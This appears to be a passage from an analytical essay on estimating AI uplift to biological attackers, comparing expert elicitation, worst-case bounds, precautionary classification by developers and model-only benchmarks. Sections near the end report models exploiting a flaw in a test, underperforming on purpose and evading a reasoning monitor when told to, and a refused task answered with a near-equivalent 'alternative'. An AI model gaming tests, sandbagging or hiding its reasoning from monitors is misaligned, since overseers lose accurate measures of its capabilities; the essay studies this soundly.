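The equal split is only one possibility. Scale-up alone could account for the whole factor of 2.5 if its success rate rose from 20% to 50%, as could dissemination if its rate rose from 30% to 75%. Acquisition could not, because its success rate can't more than double. A specialist who won't put a probability distribution on AI's help with dissemination may still be able to judge whether a rise from 30% to 41% is believable.

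In the example, modest help from AI at every stage would be enough to produce a fivefold ratio. Anyone confident that the ratio is below five must therefore be confident that AI helps very little at most of the untested stages. It is much easier to doubt that the ratio reaches 50, because that would require near-certain success at several stages at once.

If the target is a chance of success instead of a ratio, the joint ratio needed to reach it depends on the baselines. Reaching a 1% chance takes a joint ratio of 3.3 with the example's baselines, but 33 if the baseline for dissemination is 3%.

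Anterola and colleagues make a similar calculation for safeguards against cyberattacks. Under their central assumptions, the harm would fall to the $1 billion reference only if a developer reduced effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. They call this figure a target for auditors to check and say it is not evidence that any existing access programme meets that target.

### Precautionary classification

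AI developers have used a less formal kind of worst case. Their safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, and a company can apply them before it knows whether the model has crossed it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a decision for Claude Opus 4. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the stricter standard was necessary, but "could not rule out the need" for it. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, explains that the company's policy required stronger protection both for models that reached a threshold and for models it had not shown to be far enough below one. Anthropic also acted early so that it could test and improve the protections before it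 was certain to need them.

OpenAI made the same kind of decision in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability as a "precautionary approach". The *GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI lacks "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High. OpenAI had already used nearly identical wording for an earlier product in *ChatGPT agent*.

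Each company treated its model as having the most dangerous level of capability it couldn't rule out. Neither calculated an upper bound or assumed the worst imaginable outcome. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next, still stricter standard. This approach helps when some stages are untested, because safeguards can cover a whole attack even if nobody knows where AI helps most. Anthropic aimed its new protections at extended help across the entire process, not at single facts anyone could look up.

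The practice has continued into late 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5, released in April, as having High capability in biology. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having the lower of its two levels of chemical and biological capability, which covers known weapons.

Anthropic has been less cautious about the higher level, which concerns help for expert teams with novel weapons. In *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card that also covers the more capable Mythos 5, it judges that the models do not cross this threshold. But it calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A strict worst-case rule would have required Anthropic to assume that the threshold had been crossed, given that much doubt. Anthropic also concluded that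 Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold, and *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that it based most of its case on the model's failures in tests run by people.

In cybersecurity, a developer has at least once taken precautions against a capability that it later concluded its model had. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "Critical" capability, its highest level, in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

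OpenAI could settle the question in under four weeks because it could test whether Astra's attacks on well-protected software worked. Nobody can run the equivalent test for dissemination, so a precautionary classification in biology can last for years without anyone finding out whether it was necessary.

### Whether worst cases can justify anything

Critics can object that this reasoning would support almost any restriction, and the worked example partly supports their objection. The untested stages contribute a factor of 33 to the upper ratio of 67. That factor depends only on the stages' baselines, so it would be the same for a weaker AI system, a search engine or a textbook that nobody had tested at those stages. An unqualified upper bound is therefore no reason to restrict one of them and not another.

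Defenders of precaution can accept this and still require some evidence about the particular system before acting on a worst case, as Anthropic did in 2025. It judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold and that Claude Sonnet 4 had improved but was not close to it. Opus 4 did clearly better on the company's tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had seen. Dissemination was equally untested for all three models, so the worst case for that stage was the same. Anthropic changed its safeguards only for Opus 4, which had the stronger test results.

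The decision should also account for the harm a restriction could do. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety and favour erring on the side of safety when data are limited, but in the worst case, blocking legitimate biology delays treatments and defences. Developers have acknowledged some of these drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It kept its blocks on work with obvious potential for misuse, such as virology.

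This answers the objection only if a model could be shown to fall below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model crosses even the company's lower threshold, because the wording is imprecise. The company adds that the higher threshold, read literally, would cover many existing models. When a threshold is that vague, "we cannot rule it out" is true of almost every capable model, and the precaution becomes permanent. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the new protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but its announcement did not specify which results would lead to that conclusion. A developer that wants to be able to correct its worst case should publish in advance which results would change it and when it will check for them.

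## Substituting tests of the model alone

The worst case for an untested stage is the same whichever AI system an attacker uses, so an estimator who wants to distinguish between systems needs evidence about each one. Developers already collect a great deal of this evidence by testing each model alone.

### The case for testing the model

Model-only tests are quicker than human trials. SecureBio had one week in April 2026 to test two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ran four sets of difficult biology questions and two sets of computer-based tasks, repeating most of them at least ten times. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended, by which time developers had released newer models.

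Testers can also give every new model the same questions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological safety tests. They found that benchmarks, by which they mean sets of questions that a computer can mark, were the only tests that made it easy to compare results numerically over time and between companies.

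SecureBio tries to make each test measure a single capability. Cai (2025) explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that researchers can then combine the tests that matter for one route of attack, and recombine them if the threat changes. This suits the product formula, which needs a separate number for each stage.

The best argument for testing the model alone on an untested stage is that testers can ask it about dissemination without anyone rehearsing dissemination. Developers and testers have made limited public use of this advantage. Detailed questions and answers about the most dangerous steps would be hazardous to publish, and SecureBio's best-known benchmark leaves out overtly hazardous material.

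### What the tests score

In **troubleshooting benchmarks**, the model reads a description of a failed experiment and must identify the cause or the remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four such tests. OpenAI chose them because it suspects that practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main obstacles for novices.

| Test | Task | Human comparison | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
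|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Select every true statement and no false one (322 questions) | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists, whose mean was 22.1% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Explain how to fix a published procedure that contains a planted error (108 questions) | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose one of four answers (60 questions) | 80%, from taking the experts' most common answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
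| TroubleshootingBench | Find and correct errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

VCT, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are mainly relevant to the laboratory production stage. Only the tacit-knowledge test covers all five stages on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI reports only its total score. If the questions are split evenly, each stage has 12. A model that could answer 80% of all possible questions about dissemination could easily get anywhere from 7 to 12 of those right, so even a published score for that stage would be a very rough measure of the model's ability.

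Ho and Berg think VCT is more informative than the older benchmarks. Its questions target practical virology knowledge that people can't easily find online. ProtocolQA instead puts artificial errors into public procedures, and a real attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench partly to avoid this problem. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, and if a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps.

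**Graded long answers** are closer to what someone might ask an AI system to write. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific built a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, and Anterola and colleagues list GPT-5 as having saturated it at all five stages, meaning its scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish it from a better model. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Each answer is graded against a list of points that must appear and points that must not. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 68%, above every human expert who took the test. Astra scored 61.6%. The human comparison is fairly rough because experts often answer only some of the questions. Such tests are more informative about planning and specialist design than about any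 physical stage.

SecureBio also has its own scientists question models without a fixed script. Three of them spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5 and were impressed by its reasoning. After similar sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, they concluded that it could help experts but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. These sessions can reveal weaknesses that a fixed test would miss, but they don't produce a number for the product formula.

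**Agent tasks** give the model software tools and ask it to complete a piece of work. SecureBio's tasks include programming a laboratory robot, designing proteins and rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. On the rebuilding task, a version of Astra without safeguards recovered 83% of the tools' published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on another set of tasks, which covered DNA design, the screening of DNA orders and laboratory automation. Most agent tasks provide evidence about the design and laboratory production stages, while the screening task provides evidence about acquisition.

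OpenAI uses four harder tasks to check whether a model could help experts create novel threats. The model has to predict experimental results, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra did not reach OpenAI's threshold on any of the four. Three of the thresholds rest partly on a survey that asked 14 outside experts what score would be worrying, so they are another form of expert judgement rather than a measurement of how well people do the task.

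### Coverage by stage

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues assessed the available indicators of biological risk. They asked whether each one could still register improvement, whether the wider field had validated it, and whether it was relevant to real risk. The table groups the model-only tests by the stages to which Anterola and colleagues assigned them.

| Stage | Model-only tests | State in July 2026 |
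|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Long-form questions | Saturated |
| Acquisition | One family of agent tests, from OpenAI | Methods unpublished; saturation unknown |
| Enhancement | VCT; a test of predicting function from genetic sequence; ProtocolQA, which also covers earlier stages | Room to improve on the first two; ProtocolQA approaching saturation |
| Formulation | TroubleshootingBench, in part | New and unsaturated |
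| Delivery | None | – |
| Evasion | None | – |

In OpenAI's September results, Astra scored below the expert mark on ProtocolQA, so that test can still measure more improvement than the July assessment suggests. OpenAI now thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, which would leave no test for formulation. TroubleshootingBench was already only loosely related to formulation, because its questions come from ordinary laboratory procedures.

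The assessment also leaves out SecureBio's screening task, a second source of evidence on acquisition. The task covers one check on one kind of order. The version of Astra without safeguards scored 0.728, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726, and gave the first answer to earn full marks. SecureBio's reviewers still doubted that the answer would work reliably in practice. Even if it did, an attacker would face other obstacles to obtaining materials.

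Scale-up has no dedicated indicator either, since Anterola and colleagues do not treat it as a separate stage. Model-only tests are therefore scarcest at the stages that human trials have also missed, probably for overlapping reasons. Writing a good test question requires knowing the right answer and being able to check it. Thousands of scientists can do that for a question about a failed cell culture, but very few people have practical experience of dissemination, and those who do have good reasons not to share it.

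Cybersecurity avoids much of this difficulty because an AI system can carry out the attack itself. Anterola and colleagues use a simulated company network in which a model attempts a 32-step intrusion. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. These are success rates for a whole attack, though against a simulated target. No biological test gives an equivalent rate, because a person still has to do the physical work.

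### From a score to a person's success

A benchmark score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and nobody has established how to convert it into an uplift ratio.

Dividing a model's score by a human expert's score compares the model with an expert, whereas uplift compares a novice who has the model with a similar novice who doesn't. The ratio also varies with the test and the human baseline. On VCT, Astra's ratio is 2.5 against the average virologist but 1.8 against the 80th percentile. On ProtocolQA, it is 0.77. On the tacit-knowledge test, no model can have a ratio above 1.25, because the human baseline is already 80%.

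Suppose an estimator takes the shortcut anyway in the worked example. The test scores suggest ratios of 2 for acquisition and 3 for scale-up, and the estimator enters 1 for dissemination because no test covers it. With the measured ratio of 2 for laboratory production, the end-to-end ratio is

$$2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1 = 12,$$

and the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 0.15% to 1.8%. This assumes that every attacker obtains the materials, since a ratio of 2 takes acquisition from 50% to 100%.

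People are unlikely to turn all of a model's apparent advantage into success. Let $s$ be the ratio that the score suggests and $\lambda$ the fraction of its excess over 1 that people actually achieve. The ratio to enter is then

$$r = 1 + \lambda(s - 1).$$

If $\lambda$ is one half, the ratios for acquisition and scale-up fall to 1.5 and 2, and the end-to-end ratio falls from 12 to 6.

| Fraction passed on ($\lambda$) | Acquisition | Scale-up | End-to-end ratio | Chance of success |
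|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.30% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.56% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.90% |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 1.31% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1.80% |

The test scores are identical in every row, so the choice of $\lambda$ alone changes the answer by a factor of six. The scale-up stage illustrates why $\lambda$ can't be derived from a test score. Suppose that out of 100 attempts without AI, 20 succeed, 40 fail for lack of money or equipment, and 40 fail because the attacker can't solve a technical problem. Advice could rescue at most the last 40, which would raise the number of successes from 20 to 60, a ratio of 3.

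If the model can solve 60% of these problems, and the attacker describes the problem properly and follows the advice correctly half the time, AI turns 40 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12 failed attempts into successes. Success rises to 32%, a ratio of 1.6, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. A model that solved 90% of the problems would do so for 18 attempts and bring the ratio to 1.9. A good benchmark could help to estimate the share of problems the model can solve, but it provides no evidence about how well attackers use the advice or how many failures advice could prevent.

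Laboratory production has both test scores and a human trial, so one could try to estimate $\lambda$ there and apply it to other stages. When VCT came out in 2025, the leading model scored about twice as high as the average virologist, which suggests a ratio of 2. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for their core tasks was 1.32, which makes $\lambda$ about a third. But the 95% interval around 1.32 allows $\lambda$ to be anywhere from about −0.3, which would mean AI hinders the work, to about 1.4. The study of novices solving biology problems on a computer found a ratio of 4.16, which would put $\lambda$ above 3. So $\lambda$ is uncertain even at the stage with the best evidence, and it appears to vary greatly with the kind of work. No measurement determines it for scale-up or dissemination.

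Anthropic's trials with written protocols provide a second comparison. Anterola and colleagues give approximate VCT scores of 35%, 38% and 42% for Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. Measured uplift rose from 1.82 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the reversal could be chance. Still, an estimator who assumed that uplift rises whenever the VCT score does would have wrongly predicted an increase for Opus 4.6.

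### High scores and a null trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models chosen for their performance on relevant biology benchmarks, but access to those models made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. This result is the biggest challenge so far to using benchmark scores in place of human trials.

In the chat logs, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the task on which AI appeared to help most. To assemble DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, which the models often got wrong. This may partly explain the gap. Participants also had to work out what to ask, whereas a benchmark gives the model a clear description written by an expert. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced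 that it would have helped.

One reply from defenders of benchmarks is that the models in the trial date from mid-2025, and that the leading VCT score has since risen from 43.8% to 57.8%, according to SecureBio's testing of Astra. This is a reasonable argument for expecting more uplift now, but no newer trial has tested it. Defenders could make the same reply to every trial, because better models will always have appeared by the time the results come out.

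The participants were also novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the trial, prior biology experience did not significantly change AI's effect on cell culture, but almost all participants had little experience, so this result is weak evidence about trained users.

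Eight weeks may have been too short. The AI group was further along at most intermediate steps, and some of its members might have finished with more time. But some of the control group might have finished too, and a longer trial could just as well have narrowed the gap.

Low statistical power is the most convincing reply because it doesn't depend on guesses about other models or users. The trial was too small to show that high scores are irrelevant to uplift. But it is evidence against the most alarming readings of those scores, since its pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62. A ratio of 3 or 4, taken from a mid-2025 benchmark and applied to novices' laboratory work, would have been above that limit.

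### When scores overstate uplift

A model's test scores exaggerate AI's effect when people fail for reasons that information can't fix. Ho and Berg describe two such obstacles that developers' tests do not fully address: manual skill that people acquire only through practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists do not treat it as much more important than other obstacles. They also note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. At the dissemination stage, where physical and operational barriers matter even more, a high score on written questions would be weaker evidence of AI's effect.

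Model-only tests have no control group, so their scores also exaggerate uplift when people could have found the answers online. A model can score 90% on questions that anyone could answer with a search engine. This is less of a problem for VCT, because the virologists who averaged 22.1% had internet access and were answering questions in their own specialities. Much of the material for the saturated planning questions may be easy to find, which could account for most of the apparent gain.

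A model can also get a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test. One OpenAI test asked models to pick out working proteins from sets of five candidates, without telling them how many worked. Some interim versions of OpenAI's models inferred that there was only one, because a label in the test software included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI found the flaw by reading the models' transcripts and has retired the test. The released version of Astra scored zero on it, so the flaw did not inflate that result. But an estimator who sees only final scores can't check for such problems.

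### When scores understate uplift

Refusals lower a score without showing that the model lacks the knowledge. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's 63.3% equals 38 correct answers out of 60. Counting refusals and partial refusals as correct raises this to 54, or 90%, so 16 of the questions that Astra refused or partly refused had earned no credit in the raw score. Removing those 16 from the total, as SecureBio does with refusals, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both adjusted scores exceed the experts' 80%, while the raw score is well below it, so whether Astra passes depends on how refusals are counted.

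Each adjustment for refusals has its own bias. Counting every refusal as correct assumes that the model would have answered those questions correctly. Removing refused questions can leave too few to give a reliable score. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of one SecureBio test, so its adjusted score depends on a small and probably unrepresentative remainder. A refusal may also contain useful help. GPT-5.5 refused in every run of one agent task, but then often suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

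The estimator has to decide which version of the model the attacker would have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model, with Fable having extra safeguards in areas such as biology. If the attacker uses the public product, the estimate depends on the safeguarded version and the chance of getting round its safeguards, but the version without them is a better guide if the attacker has stolen the model. SecureBio found that the released GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore give a member of the public very different amounts of help.

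Missing tools have a similar effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software for planning and using other programs can make a system more capable than the model alone. VCT covers only single exchanges, as Cai points out, so it can't measure whether a model would help someone recover from a mistake over several days. That kind of help may be much of what a persistent novice needs.

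Once a test is saturated, a better model can't score much higher, even if it would help people more. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed every expert who took VCT. Later models' scores can still be compared with one another, but comparing them with the experts' scores no longer helps to tell the models apart.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and do worse on purpose. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's weaker results in Anthropic's trial. When OpenAI instructed its models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The experiment shows that the models can underperform when told to, but it is not evidence that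 Astra did so in its biology tests.

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more. When it counts refusals as correct answers, it describes the resulting scores as an upper bound on performance. Both bounds apply to the model's performance, not human uplift. Uplift could be far smaller than a score suggests at a stage that depends on equipment, or larger at a stage where the test used the wrong questions.

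Ho and Berg conclude that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to help much, but a model that can answer them may or may not. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of models that would substantially help an attacker pass a test, and so do 60% of models that wouldn't. An estimator who starts with even odds that a model would substantially help should raise that probability to 61% after a pass and lower it to 11% after a fail. This is why Ho and Berg could find the evidence for AI-assisted attacks by amateurs weak and still agree with Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards for Opus 4. The model's high scores didn't establish that it was dangerous, but they meant that the tests could no longer rule the danger out.

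That reasoning holds only if the failing model did its best and had suitable tools. If harmful models deliberately failed 30% of the time, only 66.5% of them would pass, and a failed test would leave the estimator with a 46% probability that the model is harmful, close to the 50% they started with.

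## How the four options compare, and which decision each one suits

For the same attacker and the same laboratory result, the four options give end-to-end ratios anywhere from 2 to 67.

| Option | End-to-end ratio | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Likely direction of bias | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no help | 2 | 0.30% | Usually too low | AI has no net effect at the three untested stages |
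| Ask experts (medians) | About 4 | 0.59% | Either way, and below the experts' own average | Experts can judge help that nobody has measured |
| Best and worst cases | 2 to 67 | 0.30% to 10% | The upper end is far too high as an estimate | The baselines are right, and AI does not lower the attacker's chances |
| Test the model alone | 6 to 12 | 0.90% to 1.8% | Too high where physical barriers matter, too low where no test exists | People turn at least half of the model's apparent advantage into success |

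The order of these ratios comes from invented inputs, and real inputs could easily change it. If people achieved only a quarter of the model's apparent advantage, the same test scores would give a ratio of 3.75, slightly below the experts' median. The experts' average, which was 5.3 or 8.9 depending on how their errors were related, is close to the model-only range. Only the outer limits are fixed, as long as the assumptions behind them hold.

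### Matching the figure to the decision

Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards if AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by five. One analyst reports that nobody has shown that the model reaches this threshold, and another reports that nobody has ruled it out. Both are right if the bounds on the multiplier are 2 and 67. They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about who has the burden of proof. Much of the argument over how to fill the gaps is also about the burden of proof.

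A lower bound above the threshold shows that the model has crossed it. The no-help estimate of 2 would be enough for a threshold of 1.5, if the laboratory ratio is right and AI does not reduce the attacker's chances at other stages. The same estimate can't show that a model is below a threshold, because any uplift at an untested stage would raise the ratio. Only an upper bound below the threshold can show that, and the upper bound of 67 is higher than any threshold a company is likely to choose.

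Weighing a safeguard's costs against its benefits requires a mean estimate. A safeguard that removed all of AI's help from 1,000 attempts would prevent 1.5 successful attacks according to the no-help estimate, 4.4 according to the experts' medians, and between 6.4 and 11.8 according to the experts' mean. If the safeguard cost as much as the damage from five successful attacks, a company using the medians would reject it, while one using the mean would adopt it.

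| Decision | Figure needed | Most suitable option |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model has crossed a threshold | Lower bound | Assume no help |
| Show that it has not | Upper bound | Worst case |
| Weigh a safeguard's costs and benefits | Mean | Expert distributions |
| Choose which models to study further | Ranking of models | Model-only tests |
| Choose where in the chain to add a safeguard | Baseline and ratio at each stage | Expert estimates by stage |

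The last decision also depends on the attacker, so a single end-to-end ratio can't help anyone choose between protective measures. RAND (2026) recommends nine layers of protection against AI-enabled biological attacks and expects their effects to vary by attacker. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while raising the chance of getting caught may be a better way to deter a well-funded group.

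Developing a safeguard and switching it on are separate decisions. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. If a safeguard turns out to be unnecessary, the company has mostly wasted engineering time, so a plausible worst case may be enough to justify developing it. Switching it on blocks researchers' requests for as long as it stays on, and this continuing harm is better weighed against the mean estimate of risk.

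The choice also depends on whether the developer can reverse a release. METR argues that a developer can rely on cheaper tests between trials if it can tighten the safeguards after the next trial. In that case, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so it has more reason to consider the upper end of the range before release.

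### One figure used for several purposes

Righetti uses his model of lone attackers to compare the expected harm with the $100 billion that OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm. He values about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at roughly $100 billion, or $8.3 million each. He also suggests that the risk would move to a more serious category in a national risk register, and says such estimates can help people weigh safeguards.

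The medians from Righetti's reviewers imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death, so whether the harm exceeds $100 billion depends on whose central estimate one uses. Righetti's own range with AI runs from 1,200 deaths, worth about $10 billion, to 305,000, so his calculation neither establishes that the harm would exceed $100 billion nor rules it out.

An estimate of 12,000 additional deaths is probably too low for weighing costs and benefits, because it appears to be the difference between two medians. Multiplying Righetti's central annual probabilities by his average of 2.5 million deaths gives about 22,500. Neither figure suits a risk register, because registers usually rate likelihood and impact separately, and expected deaths combine the two.

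Anthropic's 2025 trial of written plans shows the problem with a threshold. Anthropic set 2.8 as the highest acceptable ratio and measured 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. *Primers • Claude 4*, a third-party summary of the system card, gives the two average scores as 63% and 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. If those margins are limits on the averages, the ratio could be from 1.3 to 6.3. If they describe the spread among participants, the 95% interval would still be roughly 1.8 to 3.6 with groups of about nine people.

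The point estimate of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but both intervals include 2.8, so the result does not rule out a ratio above the limit. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat it as a pass. Anthropic said the result was too close to the limit, but the width of the interval is a stronger reason.

Comparing a model with another AI system suits a decision about whether to release the model, because someone who can already use the other system gains only the difference between the two. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices planned better with an early version of the company's Beam model than with Kimi K3, a rival model. Such a comparison doesn't give the ratio for an end-to-end estimate whose baseline excludes AI. If Kimi K3 tripled a person's chance of success and Beam raised it by a further tenth, the ratio would be 1.1 relative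 to Kimi K3 but 3.3 relative to no AI.

If ten successive releases each multiplied the chance of success by 1.1, together they would multiply it by 2.6, though no single developer would have seen a large increase. Reflection reports that its result was not statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several, but the trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

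### The trigger proposed in July 2026

Anterola and colleagues have proposed a trigger that all developers could share. Experts would estimate a range for AI's uplift at each stage. A simulation would combine these estimates, and the trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the end-to-end ratio exceeded a preset value, such as 2. Based on the weakest-link argument, the uplift would also have to be concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery. Expert-level scores on laboratory troubleshooting tests would be required but would not set off the trigger alone.

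Nobody can run the simulation yet because nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates it needs, which is why Anterola and colleagues call their proposal a "target specification". They also leave open whether experts' conditional probabilities would fully capture the links between stages.

Even with those estimates, parts of the rule would need more work. The preset value of 2 comes from Anthropic's trials, where it applied to scores for written protocols, not to chances of success.

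The 90th percentile also makes the trigger sensitive to how unsure the experts are. In the worked example, their medians for the three untested stages multiply to 1.98, just below 2. With the independent errors assumed earlier, the 90th percentile of that product is

$$1.98 \times e^{1.28 \times 0.866} \approx 6.0$$

before capping any stage at 100%. A rule based on the median would leave the trigger off and a rule based on the 90th percentile would set it off, although the experts' answers are the same.

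If the experts' median ratio were 1 at every untested stage, the 90th percentile would still be about 3. To keep that percentile below 2, the panel would have to be 90% sure that each stage's ratio was between about 0.6 and 1.7. A panel could therefore set off the trigger by becoming less certain, even if no one on it believed that AI was more likely to help than to hinder. Someone who wants a precautionary rule may accept that, but an estimator should still publish the median next to the 90th percentile so that readers can see whether the panel expects uplift or doesn't know.

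The word "concentrated" also needs a definition. Taking logarithms is one way to divide a product among its stages. With a ratio of 2 for the laboratory and the experts' medians elsewhere, acquisition, scale-up and dissemination together account for half of the total on a log scale. But Anterola and colleagues do not treat scale-up as a separate stage. If a panel counted it as laboratory work, acquisition and dissemination would account for only 20%, and the trigger might not apply.

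Anterola and colleagues also set their trigger at a larger scale of harm than the California law they compare it with, which covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths. They aim the trigger at mass-casualty attacks because developers wrote their thresholds for such attacks. They acknowledge that it would miss some cases the law covers, and describe it as a complement to the law's threshold.

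### Combining the options

Most real estimates can use all four options, as long as each is used for a different purpose. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate how much a given test score would change each probability in the risk model. The experts can then use model-only test results in their answers, and the estimator doesn't need a formula to convert scores into ratios.

The experts should also see how people perform with the model, because an expert shown only the model's scores would probably expect too much uplift. Hindustan Times reports that biology novices using LLMs scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Part of the gap exists because the latest models are better than the ones the novices used. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study behind the novices' score, found that models working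 alone often beat the people using them.

Trials can also understate risk. According to METR, 40% of participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them troubleshoot experiments. If more practised users would upload images, the trial may understate what a persistent attacker could gain.

Once the experts have answered, bounds can expose mistakes. Someone who gives a ratio of 2.5 for acquisition and accepts its baseline of 50% has implied a success rate of 125%. The organiser should ask them to reconsider both numbers, since they may doubt the baseline rather than the ratio. A break-even calculation can also expose a contradiction, such as when an expert thinks an end-to-end ratio of five is implausible but has given stage ratios that multiply to more than five.

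As another check, an estimator could show each expert how far their own forecast was from the laboratory result before asking about an untested stage. METR reports that the result surprised most specialists and superforecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of current risk afterwards. It also found registered predictions very useful for interpreting the trial.

A report should give the no-help figure, which assumes AI has no effect at the untested stages, beside the final estimate. In the example, the no-help figure is 2 and the estimate using the experts' medians is 3.96. The factor of 1.98 between them depends on the experts' judgement, so a reader who distrusts the panel can use the no-help figure instead.

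Averaging the four options' results would be a mistake. The no-help figure is also one of the bounds, so an average would count it twice. The test scores have already influenced the experts, so adding the model-only estimate would count the scores twice. The upper bound of 67 would dominate an ordinary average, even though nobody offers it as an estimate of the true value.

### What readers need in order to replace an assumption

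*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, but the standard does not yet cover everything such studies should report. Gupta and colleagues note that the standard's creators checked developers' reports and found none that met all the criteria.

An end-to-end estimate needs further details, because much of it comes from outside any study:

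- the kind of attacker, the time allowed and the tools available without AI
- every stage and its baseline, including whether retries and alternative routes count
- the value at each untested stage, who or what supplied it, and which version of the model it assumes, with or without safeguards
- the interval around each measured ratio, and how far the errors at different stages go together
- whether the headline figure is a median, a mean, a percentile or a bound
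- the claims that the estimate can't support, and the date for repeating it.

With this information, a reader who thinks AI gives no help with dissemination can divide 3.96 by the experts' 1.1 and get 3.6. A reader who thinks the baseline for dissemination is a tenth as high can keep the ratio and divide the chance of success by ten. Replacing an assumption behind a mean is harder, because the mean depends on the whole distribution. Righetti offers an online calculator for this, where readers can enter their own values and see the effect.

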